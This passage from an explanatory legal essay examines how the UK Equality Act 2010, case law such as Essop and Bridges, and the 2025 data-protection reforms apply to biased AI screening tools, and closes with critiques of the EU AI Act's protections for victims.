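The EU AI Act does not apply to a British employer that uses a tool only in Britain, and the UK has no general AI statute. The main law on discriminatory tools is therefore the Equality Act 2010, which covers England, Wales and Scotland. Its definition of indirect discrimination is similar to the EU's. An employer whose rule disadvantages a group must show that the rule is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim.

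In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), civil servants had to pass a skills assessment before they could be promoted. Black and minority ethnic candidates passed at 40.3 per cent of the rate of white candidates, and candidates aged 35 or older passed at 37.4 per cent of the rate of younger ones. Nobody could explain the gaps, but the UK Supreme Court held that the claimants did not have to prove what caused them. A job applicant with similar figures for an AI screening tool would not need to show what inside the model had caused the gap. The employer could still try to justify using the tool or show that this applicant had failed for an unrelated reason.

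UK claimants find it as hard to get the figures as claimants in the rest of Europe. In *Royal Mail v Efobi* (2021), a postman with qualifications in computing had applied unsuccessfully for more than 30 technical and managerial jobs at Royal Mail. He argued that the tribunal should draw conclusions from the company's failure to call as witnesses the people who had rejected him. The Supreme Court ruled against him, holding that a claimant must first prove facts that could support a finding of discrimination.

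Under the Act, an employer is also responsible for what its agent does with the employer's authority, and the agent can be liable too. In *Kemeh v Ministry of Defence* (2014), the Court of Appeal gave "agent" its ordinary common law meaning and held that a catering contractor's employee was not the ministry's agent merely because she worked on its base. A vendor could argue that it is also just a contractor, but the claimant would answer that rejecting applicants on the employer's behalf is much closer to acting as its agent than providing catering is. British courts have not settled how this applies to software, and they could follow or reject the reasoning in *Mobley v. Workday*.

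It is also unlawful to instruct, cause or induce someone to discriminate, but only if the instigator is in a position to discriminate against the person they influence, as a manager is with staff. A vendor may not have that relationship with its customer. Anyone who knowingly helps another person to break the Act can also be liable. A vendor would be at risk if it learned that its screener was unlawfully rejecting disabled applicants and kept supplying it, unless it had reasonably relied on the employer's assurance that the practice was lawful. A model developer would probably not be at risk if it knew only of a general bias in its model.

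### What public bodies must check before they buy

Section 149 of the Equality Act also requires public bodies to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination when they carry out their functions. *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020) is the leading case on how this duty applies to software that a public body buys.

The police ran a trial of facial recognition that compared people in public places with a watchlist, and Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner in Cardiff, challenged it. The supplier said it had trained the software on a wide range of faces but would not disclose the details, which it considered commercially confidential. The Court of Appeal found no proof that the software was biased. It still ruled against the police on this point because they had never tried to find out, either directly or through independent checks, whether the software had an unacceptable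 bias by race or sex. The Court accepted that the supplier might have good reasons for secrecy, but held that the police could not delegate their duty and that having an officer check every match was not enough to meet it.

The same reasoning applies to a council that buys a tool to summarise care records. Rickman tested two models and found a gender gap in only one, so the council can't rely on a supplier's general assurances. In its guidance of September 2022, the Equality and Human Rights Commission advises public bodies to consider the duty before they buy an AI system and to keep monitoring it afterwards. Someone harmed by the tool can ask a court to review the council's decision, but a breach of the duty does not by itself entitle anyone to compensation. The grocery chain and the bank are private companies, so they have this duty only when they carry out public functions.

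### New UK rules on automated decisions

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since loosened its rules on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22, and the new rules took effect on February 5, 2026. An organisation may now make most significant decisions automatically without having to show that they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on consent. It must tell people about the decision, let them comment on it and contest it, and provide human intervention on request. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use special categories of data.

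The new rules apply only to decisions made without meaningful human involvement, so they probably still apply if a recruiter approves a list of rejections without reading it. The Court of Justice decided *SCHUFA* after Brexit, so British courts may consider it but don't have to follow it.

In November 2024 the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, published the results of its audits of companies that supply AI recruitment tools. Some tools let recruiters filter out candidates by protected traits, and others guessed candidates' gender or ethnicity from their names. The regulator made almost 300 recommendations. Such audits can reach vendors that applicants have never heard of, but they do not compensate people the tools have already rejected.

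### Does the AI Act do enough for victims?

Sandra Wachter argued in *Limitations and Loopholes in the EU AI Act and AI Liability Directives* (2024) that the Act relies too heavily on companies to assess themselves, and that the liability laws focus on material harm while neglecting bias and financial loss. The withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive has strengthened the second criticism. Even if a bank completes all the paperwork before using its screener, a borrower rejected because of her ethnic origin must still sue under a directive from 2000. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, adds that people can't challenge discriminatory decisions if they don't know how companies reached them.

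The AI Act was meant to add to equality law, and checks before use can protect people who would never sue. The records the Act requires could also help with the problem in *Meister*. Under the amended Article 77, national equality bodies can obtain a company's documentation through the regulator that enforces the Act. In countries where an equality body can bring or support lawsuits, it could use the bank's test results to raise a presumption of discrimination. A court might also count a missing bias check as one fact in the claimant's favour.

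This reply depends on the records containing something useful. Article 10 requires the bank to examine its data for bias, but not to calculate the approval rates that an equality body would need. An individual applicant also has no right to see the file. *Assessing high risk AI* (2025), from the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency, urged companies and governments to start preparing for the high-risk rules regardless of delays. If the bank records approval rates by age and sex from the day it launches its screener, it will have evidence to defend itself with in 2027, and an equality body could ask for the same figures.
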